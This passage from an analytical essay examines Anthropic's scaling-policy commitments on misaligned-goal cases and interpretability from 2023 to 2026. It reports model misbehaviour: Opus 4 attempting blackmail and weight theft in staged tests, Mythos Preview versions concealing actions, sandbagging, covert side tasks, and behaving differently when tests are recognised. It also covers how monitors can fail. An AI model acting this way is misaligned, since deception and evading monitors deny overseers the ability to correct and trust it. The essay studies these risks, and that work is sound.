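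In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the same day, the AI newsletter Obsolete accused Anthropic of breaking its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic was now treating a model as ASL-3 under a policy that, according to Obsolete, did not publicly define ASL-4. Obsolete also objected that Anthropic had abandoned the promise without drawing attention to it.

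In response, an Anthropic spokesperson first told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Hubinger, speaking for himself, called a similar accusation false. He wrote that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both and found it was not ASL-4. The results were in the system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model.

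In response to the company's addition, Obsolete pointed out that the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests meant to show that a model was approaching ASL-4. The policy did not contain these tests.

The 2023 wording partly supports each side. Anthropic had committed to developing "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols". It had defined the capabilities by the time it released Claude Opus 4, so Obsolete's original claim that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 was too broad. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards, but it could still consistently say that the model did not need them, because the capability thresholds determine that.

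Hubinger's reply also has a problem, because AI R&D-4 was not an ASL-4 threshold under the policy then in force. It required only ASL-3 security. His description better fits the 2023 sketch, which listed autonomous AI research as a possible criterion for ASL-4 and the affirmative case as one of the safeguards. But CBRN-4 alone would have been enough to show that Anthropic had named an ASL-4 threshold.

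It is harder to tell whether Anthropic defined the tests on time. In 2023 it had promised to define them before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. According to Hubinger, Anthropic had run tests for both thresholds before the release, but a system card published on release day cannot show that it met the earlier deadline. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 contain only a general procedure for designing such tests.

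Anthropic (2023) announced that it would write the ASL-4 measures before reaching ASL-3. Two years later, it had not done so and was still deferring them to a future update. That left open what part interpretability would play at ASL-4.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered whether the provisional label meant that Anthropic had not technically broken its promise, since it had never confirmed that the model was ASL-3. This defence does not fit the 2023 wording well, because the deadline depended on a model triggering the warning tests, which Anthropic had meant to be triggered before the model was dangerous. But Anthropic had since abandoned fixed tests, so it is hard to say whether Claude Opus 4 would have triggered them.

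A better defence is that Anthropic withdrew the promise 52 days before the release. The 2023 version allowed changes that the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the spokesperson pointed to this process when rejecting the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. However, the changelog weakens the claim that the October 2024 revision had already replaced the promise. If it had, Anthropic would not have needed to announce in March 2025 that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment.

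On the public evidence, it is therefore more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise about tests than that it broke it. But it did so only weeks before releasing the first model to which the promise might have applied, and a promise to prepare early is much less useful if the company can cancel it when the preparation is due.

The complaint about disclosure was partly right. Anthropic had explained the decision in the changelog at the end of version 2.1, and Obsolete corrected its article to say that a document linked from the company's version history discussed the change. But in the version history, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the commitment it replaced. Someone who read only that summary would have thought that Anthropic had just added a commitment.

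### The six questions

"We will develop" was the firmest wording Anthropic had yet used for the case about misaligned goals. But Anthropic kept the footnote that allowed it to lower its Required Safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. That footnote now covered the case too, because the case had become one of those safeguards.

The trigger for the case was the AI R&D-4 threshold, which Anthropic defined without the earlier reference to performance on representative tasks. That left more room for judgement about whether a model had reached it. But Anthropic had to be able to rule the threshold out, so it would have to make the case even for a model that only might be able to replace a junior researcher.

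Anthropic had to show, using evidence about capabilities, alignment and mitigations, that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. This evidence did not have to include interpretability research.

The deadline was clearer than in version 2.0, because Anthropic defined Required Safeguards as measures it must have in place when a model reaches the threshold. The consequences of not having made the case by then were less clear. As in version 2.0, ASL-3 security alone was enough for training to continue, so Anthropic could apparently keep training more capable models before arguing that the existing one was safe.

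The policy also required Anthropic to write a Safeguards Report for each Required Safeguard, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would approve or reject each report. Read literally, this meant that they would judge the affirmative case too. But the detailed criteria for the reports covered only misuse and theft, so the two executives had no written standard for deciding whether an argument about a model's goals was good enough.

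## October 2025 to February 2026: trial runs of the affirmative case

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case about misaligned goals for any model past the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all of an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic published two such cases, one on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 and one on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, without ever judging that a model had passed that threshold. The policy didn't specify what evidence a case should include, so the two cases show how Anthropic interpreted the requirement and how much it chose to rely on interpretability.

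### Practising on Claude Opus 4

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first case as practice for a future obligation. Anthropic wanted to learn what problems would come up in writing such a case, find gaps in its safeguards, and try out internal and outside review. The work took about six months. According to Bowman, most of the later months went into gathering information, such as who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond.

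The pilot covers sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Tampering with safety experiments would count, but flattering users or helping a person build a weapon would not. Bowman and colleagues put the risk from Opus 4 at "very low, but not fully negligible". They gave no figure because they could not agree on a precise probability.

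The policy would require Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels", whereas Bowman and colleagues set out to describe the existing risk without arguing that it met a preset standard, so they called the document a "risk report" instead of a safety case. But a month later, in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it believed the pilot would satisfy the requirement for Opus 4. It was therefore treating "very low" risk as acceptable, though the policy did not define "acceptable".

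### Three claims that depend on one another

Anthropic originally planned three largely independent arguments: first, that the model was too weak to commit catastrophic sabotage; second, that it had no intention of doing so; and third, that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. Bowman explained why none of them was enough by itself. The first fell short because, without monitoring, current models could already do real harm through simple kinds of sabotage. The second almost worked, but nobody could rule out that something unusual might, in rare cases, make the model depart from its normal behaviour. The third fell short because no leading company had all the monitoring needed to make it compelling.

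Anthropic (2025) instead combined three more modest claims about Opus 4.

The first is that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. This claim about limited capability rests on test results, everyday use and the model's similarity to earlier ones. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was hiding its real ability, partly because models had been improving gradually. If there had been no similar earlier models to compare it with, Anthropic would have hoped to rely more on evidence from inside the model.

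The second claim is that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. This claim is also about capability, but much of the evidence comes from behavioural tests. In SHADE-Arena, for example, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, it had to do machine learning research badly on purpose, but it usually either sabotaged the work obviously enough to be caught or did it adequately. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's best performance on these tests.

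The third claim, that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next, rests mainly on behavioural tests. Anthropic's audit used well over a dozen evaluations and red-teaming techniques, and people spent hundreds of hours talking to the model. In extreme staged situations, Opus 4 sometimes attempted blackmail or tried to steal its own weights, but it nearly always did so openly. Monitoring added some support. Automated checks covered most internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and staff and users reported strange behaviour. Anthropic did not consider any one of these measures strong.

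The three claims partly depend on one another. A model with dangerous goals might behave well throughout an audit, and Anthropic's main answer was that Opus 4 could not keep up such a pretence across hundreds of simulated situations without giving itself away. That answer depends on the claim about hiding its reasoning, which depends on the claim about complex tasks. So the evidence about the model's goals is convincing largely because the model was weak, and a more capable model would undermine all three claims.

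Anthropic expected this to happen fairly soon. When it published the pilot, it had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were better at recognising tests. It said the pilot did not cover either model.

### Nine routes to catastrophe

Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage could lead towards a catastrophe. They included corrupting the training data of later models, copying the model's weights to an outside server and distorting the information that reaches government decision-makers. For each one, Anthropic graded the factors that made it unlikely.

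It graded the model's lack of inclination as a strong factor for three routes and a moderate one for six. It graded monitoring and related safeguards as strong for only one route (copying the weights out), moderate for five and weak for three. The 2025 wording allowed Anthropic to rely on safeguards instead of knowledge of a model's goals, but its safeguards were not good enough for that, so it had to rely heavily on evidence about the model's inclinations.

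The case was weakest on leaks. A model that could read Anthropic's internal documents would need little skill to post them online, and a handful of successful attempts could do damage. Anthropic ran a small test in which Opus 4 found apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. Opus 4 leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run 10 times. Even if all 110 runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a leak rate of almost 3 per cent in such situations, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods were far from able to rule out such rare behaviour, but it thought a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other routes would.

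### What interpretability contributed

Anthropic wrote that it had not used interpretability, or any other tools for examining a model's internals, "in any significant way" in the audit. All three claims in the pilot would have the same support without interpretability.

Only a small part of the argument about corrupted training data would be lost. Anthropic counted future improvements in its audits as a weak factor in that argument, and expected progress in interpretability to make it harder for anyone to deploy a model that Opus 4 had corrupted. This was a forecast about research rather than a finding about Opus 4's internals.

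Anthropic believed the pilot would have met the requirement for Opus 4, so it evidently thought an affirmative case could be made without interpretability, at least for a model this limited. This is better evidence of how it understood the clause than the wording alone. In 2023, it had listed interpretability as one of three sciences that needed to advance before it could make such a case.

Anthropic did not think this approach would work indefinitely. It hoped to use interpretability in later assessments, and expected it to give firmer assurance that a model was not deliberately undermining its tests. But the ten ways it listed to strengthen the argument for Opus 4 and similar models were mostly better monitoring, training and tests. Tools for adjusting a model's internals appeared only as one possible way to improve the sabotage tests. Anthropic estimated that automatic monitoring across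 most internal use could cut the risk more than tenfold if the monitor could also stop the model. For a model as limited as Opus 4, better monitoring was probably more urgent than interpretability.

### What the reviewers doubted

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review of the pilot for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to criticise the company's safety arguments. According to Bowman, the team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR, which Bowman said had no financial relationship with Anthropic, wrote the outside review.

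METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also accepts that the risk was very low. METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks but only "mostly" agreed with the other two. It listed nine minor issues and three significant ones but thought none of them changed the conclusion.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about reasoning that a model never writes down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hide bad motives only if it worked out how to do so without writing any of its reasoning down, which Anthropic thought very unlikely. METR replied that hiding them might be simple enough to do by something like instinct, especially if training had rewarded it. A model might learn to recognise a test in the same way, without mentioning it. METR therefore thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule out that Opus 4 was behaving differently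 because it recognised its tests.

METR was also unimpressed by Anthropic's trials on deliberately misaligned models. The auditors had caught behaviour that was broad, common and easy to trigger, so their success was weak evidence that they would catch something rarer or more sophisticated.

One discovery during the review made the first of these objections more serious. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. This mattered because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if training has taught the model to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised the pilot, blamed internal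 miscommunication, and said it had moved away from the practice in newer models.

These objections are a good argument for looking inside the model, because a goal that never appears in the written reasoning might still show up in the model's internal activity. METR's suggestions included keeping better records of incidents, testing the monitors on known cases of misbehaviour and measuring how well models can tell tests from real use, but METR did not recommend interpretability.

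The review was also limited in that METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, though it saw the unredacted text. Still, the clause did not require an outside review, and this one found a mistake that Anthropic had missed.

### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published its second case, the *Sabotage Risk Report*, on 10 February 2026, shortly after it released Claude Opus 4.6. The report again concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. It lists almost the same routes to catastrophe, but leaks no longer have a separate entry.

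There are now four claims, and interpretability contributes to three of them, although the policy's wording had not changed since the pilot.

| Claim | Main evidence | Part played by interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent, dangerous goals | Earlier models, training methods and failed attempts to produce such goals with small changes to training | Some extra reassurance from limited studies of recent models |
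| The alignment assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, monitored use and outside testing | Named alongside the other evidence |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Mistakes on complex tasks, sabotage tests and trials on misaligned models | A check on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason unseen and carry out complex long-term plans | Tests of its capabilities | Not named in the claim |

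The check on test recognition is the most important of these contributions. Anthropic said the biggest challenge for its assessments was that a model might reliably recognise tests and behave differently in them. For this check, researchers identify patterns in the model's internal activity that seem to accompany the belief that it is being tested. They suppress those patterns, run the evaluation again and compare the results. If the model behaves much worse the second time, its earlier good behaviour was partly a response to being tested. Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations with and without this suppression. Grosse had suggested a similar experiment in his 2024 sketch.

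Suppressing these patterns addresses METR's worry about Opus 4 because it does not depend on the model writing down its suspicions. But if the researchers suppress the wrong patterns, the model could still recognise the test and behave as before, which would give false reassurance.

Without any interpretability evidence, Anthropic could still have argued from its experience with earlier models, the limits of this one, behavioural tests and data from real use. I think the overall conclusion would probably still have held, but the case would have been weaker on the point that most worried Anthropic. The difference is hard to judge more precisely because Anthropic did not state how much weight it gave each kind of evidence.

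Anthropic did not claim to have the precise understanding that Amodei had described at Bletchley. It wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement by studying a model in isolation. It compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is lying.

The argument from limited capability was also weakening. Opus 4.6 succeeded at SHADE-Arena 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with a hidden goal and similar ability would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught. That is reasonable for a long campaign of sabotage, since three independent attempts would all succeed only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.18³). The inference is much weaker for sabotage that needs to work only once, because the model would succeed almost one time in five.

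The behavioural audit also had gaps. In a trial on ten versions of an older model that Anthropic had instructed to behave oddly, the automated auditor identified seven. One of the three it missed was quietly underperforming at research, a form of sabotage Anthropic was trying to rule out.

METR (2026) also reviewed this case. It agreed with the conclusion but considered several of the supporting arguments weak, and would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model. Such evidence is valuable, but a company cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model. METR assessed versions of the case dated 11 February and 3 March, so its review came too late to affect the release.

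### How Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4

Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise. For AI R&D-4, it had chosen benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached those scores.

This meant only that the easy method could no longer settle whether Opus 4.5 could replace a researcher. Anthropic stressed in its *System Card* (2025) that the AI R&D-4 threshold was very high. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks might still fail to work coherently for weeks, investigate problems or collaborate with colleagues. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 would struggle with all of these.

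It also surveyed 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users in Claude Code. None of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. These people knew the model well, but they worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer, and there were only 18 of them. If one in ten heavy users had disagreed, a random sample of 18 would still have had a 15 per cent chance of including no one who did.

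Anthropic admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold. It expected models to soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can. Tests made of such tasks would then no longer distinguish models that could replace a researcher from those that could not. Anthropic said it might build longer tests, but thought it might also have to rely more on expert judgement. It considered it plausible that models with very effective supporting software were "not very far away" from the threshold.

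The same thing happened with Claude Opus 4.6, except that judgement played a larger part. The survey and staff impressions, which had supplemented the benchmarks for Opus 4.5, are the main basis for the decision in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 16 people were surveyed this time. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic described the necessary assessments as "more subjective than we would like".

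When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard required at the AI R&D-4 threshold, for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Anthropic would then "remain in RSP compliance" without having to make difficult calls about whether models near the threshold had crossed it. Deciding whether a new model is clearly better than Opus 4.5 is easier than deciding whether it can replace a researcher, although Anthropic would still decide which models qualified.

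### Did the requirement ever apply?

On the public record, no model triggered the requirement for an affirmative case. Anthropic determined that Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were all below the AI R&D-4 threshold, and its log of updates does not record any other model crossing it. The requirement was in force from 31 March 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 case.

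Anthropic arguably did more than its policy required by writing two cases for models it considered below the threshold and inviting outside criticism of both. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, took the promise of future reports to mean that Anthropic expected, in effect, to treat later models as ASL-4 for autonomy.

A less generous view is that Anthropic used its own judgement to avoid the obligation. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi was alarmed that the company could no longer use its chosen method of ruling out the threshold and went ahead based on a staff survey. He still thought it was right to release the model under ASL-3, but he objected to the process, which he thought was breaking down and not on track to give reliable answers for more capable models.

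Anthropic's earlier conduct lends some support to this criticism. In May 2024, it argued for deciding in advance which test results would be worrying, to guard against commercial pressure. In May 2025, when it could not clearly rule out the CBRN-3 weapons threshold for Opus 4, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Six months later, when its tests could no longer easily rule out AI R&D-4 for a later model, it relied on judgement to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

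For Opus 4.6, the decision made little practical difference. Anthropic had already prepared a case about misaligned goals, and the model already had ASL-3 security, the other safeguard required at AI R&D-4. A formal crossing would also have required Anthropic to show that the risk was acceptable, and probably to get formal approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic seems to have gone beyond the policy here.

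Opus 4.5 is the harder case, because Anthropic's judgement did keep the requirement from applying. Anthropic released the model without a full analysis of the risk from misaligned goals. A preliminary audit had found less misaligned behaviour than in any other recent frontier model, and Anthropic strongly believed it could make at least as good an argument as it had for Opus 4. That may well have been true, but if Anthropic had treated the model as past the threshold, it would have had to make the argument.

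## February to December 2026: version 3 names interpretability again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, two weeks after the company published its case for Claude Opus 4.6. It replaced the policy that had prompted that case. The term "affirmative case" now appears only in a changelog entry about version 2.0. The word "interpretability", missing from the policy since October 2024, appears once.

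### Company plans and industry recommendations

Up to version 2.2, Anthropic listed thresholds and the safeguards it would need when a model reached them. Version 3.0 has a table instead. Each row starts with an ability, or a way of using AI, that calls for stronger protection. The row then gives Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

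Two of the four rows deal with chemical and biological weapons, one with sabotage by AI models and one with automated research. In each, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that it has contained the danger, and lists measures the argument will probably need. These recommendations replace both the affirmative case and the plan to define higher ASLs. Anthropic explains in Appendix B that it had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

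For sabotage, the developer should argue that its AI systems "will not carry out sabotage" that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The 2023 wording was also "will not", which is firmer than the "acceptable levels" of 2025. But the 2023 case had to show that a model would not even try to undermine the safeguards, while under version 3.0 a failed attempt would not make the argument false. The version 3.0 argument can start out simple and rely mostly on the model's limited abilities.

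Anthropic recommends a higher standard once AI can automate research. The developer should then argue either that its models did not acquire dangerous goals in training or that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if they did. By that stage AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and might be good at deception. Anthropic therefore wants "very high evidentiary standards" and wants developers to examine carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. No earlier version states this problem as clearly. Evidence from inside the model would be especially valuable then, although it could also be suspect if AI systems were running the interpretability research.

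Anthropic makes weaker commitments for more serious risks. On sabotage, it expects to keep meeting the industry standard but doesn't guarantee that it will. On automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

Version 3 is stricter in one respect. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed an argument about misaligned goals only for a model that could replace a junior researcher. Version 3's sabotage row applies as soon as people rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly do lasting damage. Anthropic therefore no longer has to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher, which had become so hard with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, before it writes about the model's goals.

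### Why Anthropic would not commit alone

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, as GovAI also notes. The danger depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

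In its announcement, Anthropic said three developments had made the old approach hard to sustain. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

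Anthropic added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also described its higher ASLs as "largely undefined", which supports part of Obsolete's complaint from May 2025.

The collective action argument is convincing for security against states, but much less so for interpretability, because a developer can study its own model without anyone else's cooperation. If Anthropic promised to stop whenever it could not make a convincing argument about a model's goals, it might have to stop while competitors continued. That is a reason not to promise a pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the use of interpretability a goal instead of a commitment.

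Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development until it has one. If every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their overall reduction in risk or delay development. Both conditions require good information about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. In version 3.1, it added that it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

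### One phrase in the company plan

Version 3 names interpretability again in the row on automated research, among Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic says it will perform systematic alignment assessments, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability and adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods". The other plans cover security research, monitoring of AI development inside the company, red-teaming of safeguards against misuse, and Risk Reports.

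The industry recommendations do not mention interpretability. To guard against sabotage, Anthropic suggests restrictions on what models can access, code review, tests of models' abilities, monitoring, and evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. Interpretability could supply some of that evidence, but so could behavioural tests.

This is odd, because the industry recommendations are supposed to describe what would keep the risk reliably low. In 2023 Anthropic listed interpretability as one of the sciences that had to advance before anyone could make the safety argument. In 2026 Anthropic itself planned to use interpretability but did not say that a strong argument would need it. One explanation is that Anthropic had turned against prescribing methods in general. Amodei had also written in 2025 that it was too early for governments to require interpretability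 tests.

A footnote says that the company plans, including this "We will", summarise commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents, and do not indicate "any separate or additional plans". No other part of version 3.0 mentions interpretability, so the commitment behind the phrase was the one in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

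### The Roadmap goal

The goal was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the full wording. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 October. In May it was still the only goal Anthropic (2026) listed under alignment.

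Anthropic would keep the public Constitution in line with the one it used in training, and check a representative sample of training data against it. It would also maintain its alignment assessments and "ensure" that they used both interpretability and other techniques. It would *aim* to use interpretability in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". That phrase is the closest Anthropic came to defining "meaningfully".

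Anthropic also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by running its assessments on deliberately misaligned models. It would complete an assessment before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow temporary use of internal models before the assessment was finished.

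Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could do the work on the Constitution and the training data. It had high confidence in the alignment assessments, except for the interpretability parts. Its confidence in those was moderate because interpretability work on a new model might not be ready before the model was released. Findings that arrive after the release can improve the next assessment, but they can't help Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

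The "meaningful signal" test is sensible and can be stated more exactly. Suppose a model passes its behavioural tests, and researchers then look inside it and find nothing wrong. That result adds information only if a safe model is more likely to produce it than a dangerous model that also passed the tests.

With invented figures, say the behavioural tests leave a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If 95 per cent of safe models would get a clean result from the internal search, but only half of the dangerous ones that had passed would, the chance falls to:

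(0.02 × 0.50) ÷ (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 1 per cent

Anthropic could have shown that it had met the test without figures like these, by describing a problem that interpretability found and behavioural tests missed, or a case in which looking inside the model changed how Anthropic interpreted a behavioural result.

### Retired after 18 days

On 19 October 2026, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic removed the goal from the Roadmap. It reported on most of the parts.

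| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | It had done so | Yes |
| Check a representative sample of training data | It did this at first, then stopped doing it routinely because existing reviews already caught everything it found | Partly |
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Interpretability had become "an important part" of the method and featured in all recent system cards | Yes |
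| Aim for signal beyond behavioural methods | Nothing specific | Not shown |
| Thoroughly test the alignment arguments | It had done so with misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended | Partly |

The evidence shows that Anthropic used interpretability regularly. Its appearance in every system card does not establish that the results added anything, because a result can merely agree with the behavioural tests. Anthropic called interpretability "important", which suggests it thought the results added something, but it gave no example.

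For Opus 4.6, researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test and checked whether the model then behaved worse. Behavioural tests alone could not have provided that comparison, so I think Anthropic could reasonably have argued that it had met the standard at least once. It did not make that argument when it retired the goal.

Anthropic reported much more precisely on another goal that it removed the same day. It had promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as its public bug bounty programme. It compared the two on 24 combinations of question and safeguard, and reported that the internal method did better on 23 and tied on the other. It wrote that this was the test it had set, and it marked the goal "Completed", whereas it marked the alignment goal only "Retired".

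Anthropic explained that it wanted more time to consider which goals were most effective for alignment. The Roadmap of 19 October lists no dated alignment goal (Anthropic, 2026). The only part Anthropic explicitly kept was a plan to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer one. At the same time, it added two policy goals, neither of them about interpretability: a proposal on embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, due on 15 December, and a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027.

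The retirement left an inconsistency in the policy. Anthropic still says in the policy that its alignment assessments will meaningfully incorporate interpretability, but the footnote describes this as a summary of plans set out elsewhere, and the most specific of those plans no longer exists. The Roadmap still includes a general expectation that Anthropic will consistently carry out alignment audits by the time AI can automate research.

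Two other rules still give interpretability some protection. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description or report significant changes. If alignment assessments count as safeguards, Anthropic could not stop using interpretability in them without reporting it. Anthropic must also discuss changes to the Roadmap, and any goals it missed, in its next Risk Report.

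### How the automated-research threshold changed

Under version 3.0, a model would cross the automated-research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic revised this definition in version 3.1 and again in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It appears not to have released a later version by early December.

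Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

For a dramatic speed-up, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. Its example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

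3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in a normal year

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth at twice the rate

Anthropic calculated version 2.0's 1,000-fold figure the same way, by fitting two years of growth into one. The 81-fold figure is only an illustration, so it doesn't make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The normal rate is also defined more strictly now. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best sustained period it has seen without significant help from AI. A sustained period means at least three generations of models.

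In July Anthropic also decided that AI would not cross the threshold by speeding up research only enough to offset a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose human researchers alone could now achieve only 3-fold growth a year, and AI brings the total back up to 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since 9-fold growth amounts to two 3-fold increases in one year, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI progress that feeds on itself.

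That is a reasonable way to define runaway progress but a poor way to decide when a model's goals matter. In the example, AI would be responsible for half of the progress by this measure and would have many opportunities to sabotage the research. The sabotage row would still apply, but Anthropic's plan to use interpretability is in the other row. This mattered little while the Roadmap goal existed, because that goal had a date and did not depend on any threshold.

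The threshold is also much higher than AI R&D-4, which required a model to replace only an entry-level researcher. Even so, Anthropic may have been close to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

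METR had extensive access to unpublished data for this work. It says in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have little chance of checking how near Anthropic is to the threshold.

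### Interpretability in the 2026 risk assessments

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with shorter analyses of individual models in between. These documents show more clearly than the policy does how much Anthropic relies on interpretability.

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, makes the same four claims about sabotage as the earlier case for Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven lines of evidence that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. Interpretability was a supporting argument there and, as the word "exploratory" suggests, a limited one.

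Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers. The update puts the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The two parts of its argument address how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed.

Several of the usual reasons for confidence had weakened. The jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, so experience with earlier models counted for less. Experiments on misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 were also a less reliable guide, because that model was much weaker. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard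 of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

In its discussion of earlier models, Anthropic took further reassurance only from the "limited amount" of interpretability work it had done on recent ones. That work helped rule out that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had been hiding dangerous goals for months, which supported the argument from experience. The work was at best indirect evidence about Mythos Preview. The April document has no counterpart to the February report's heading for interpretability investigations.

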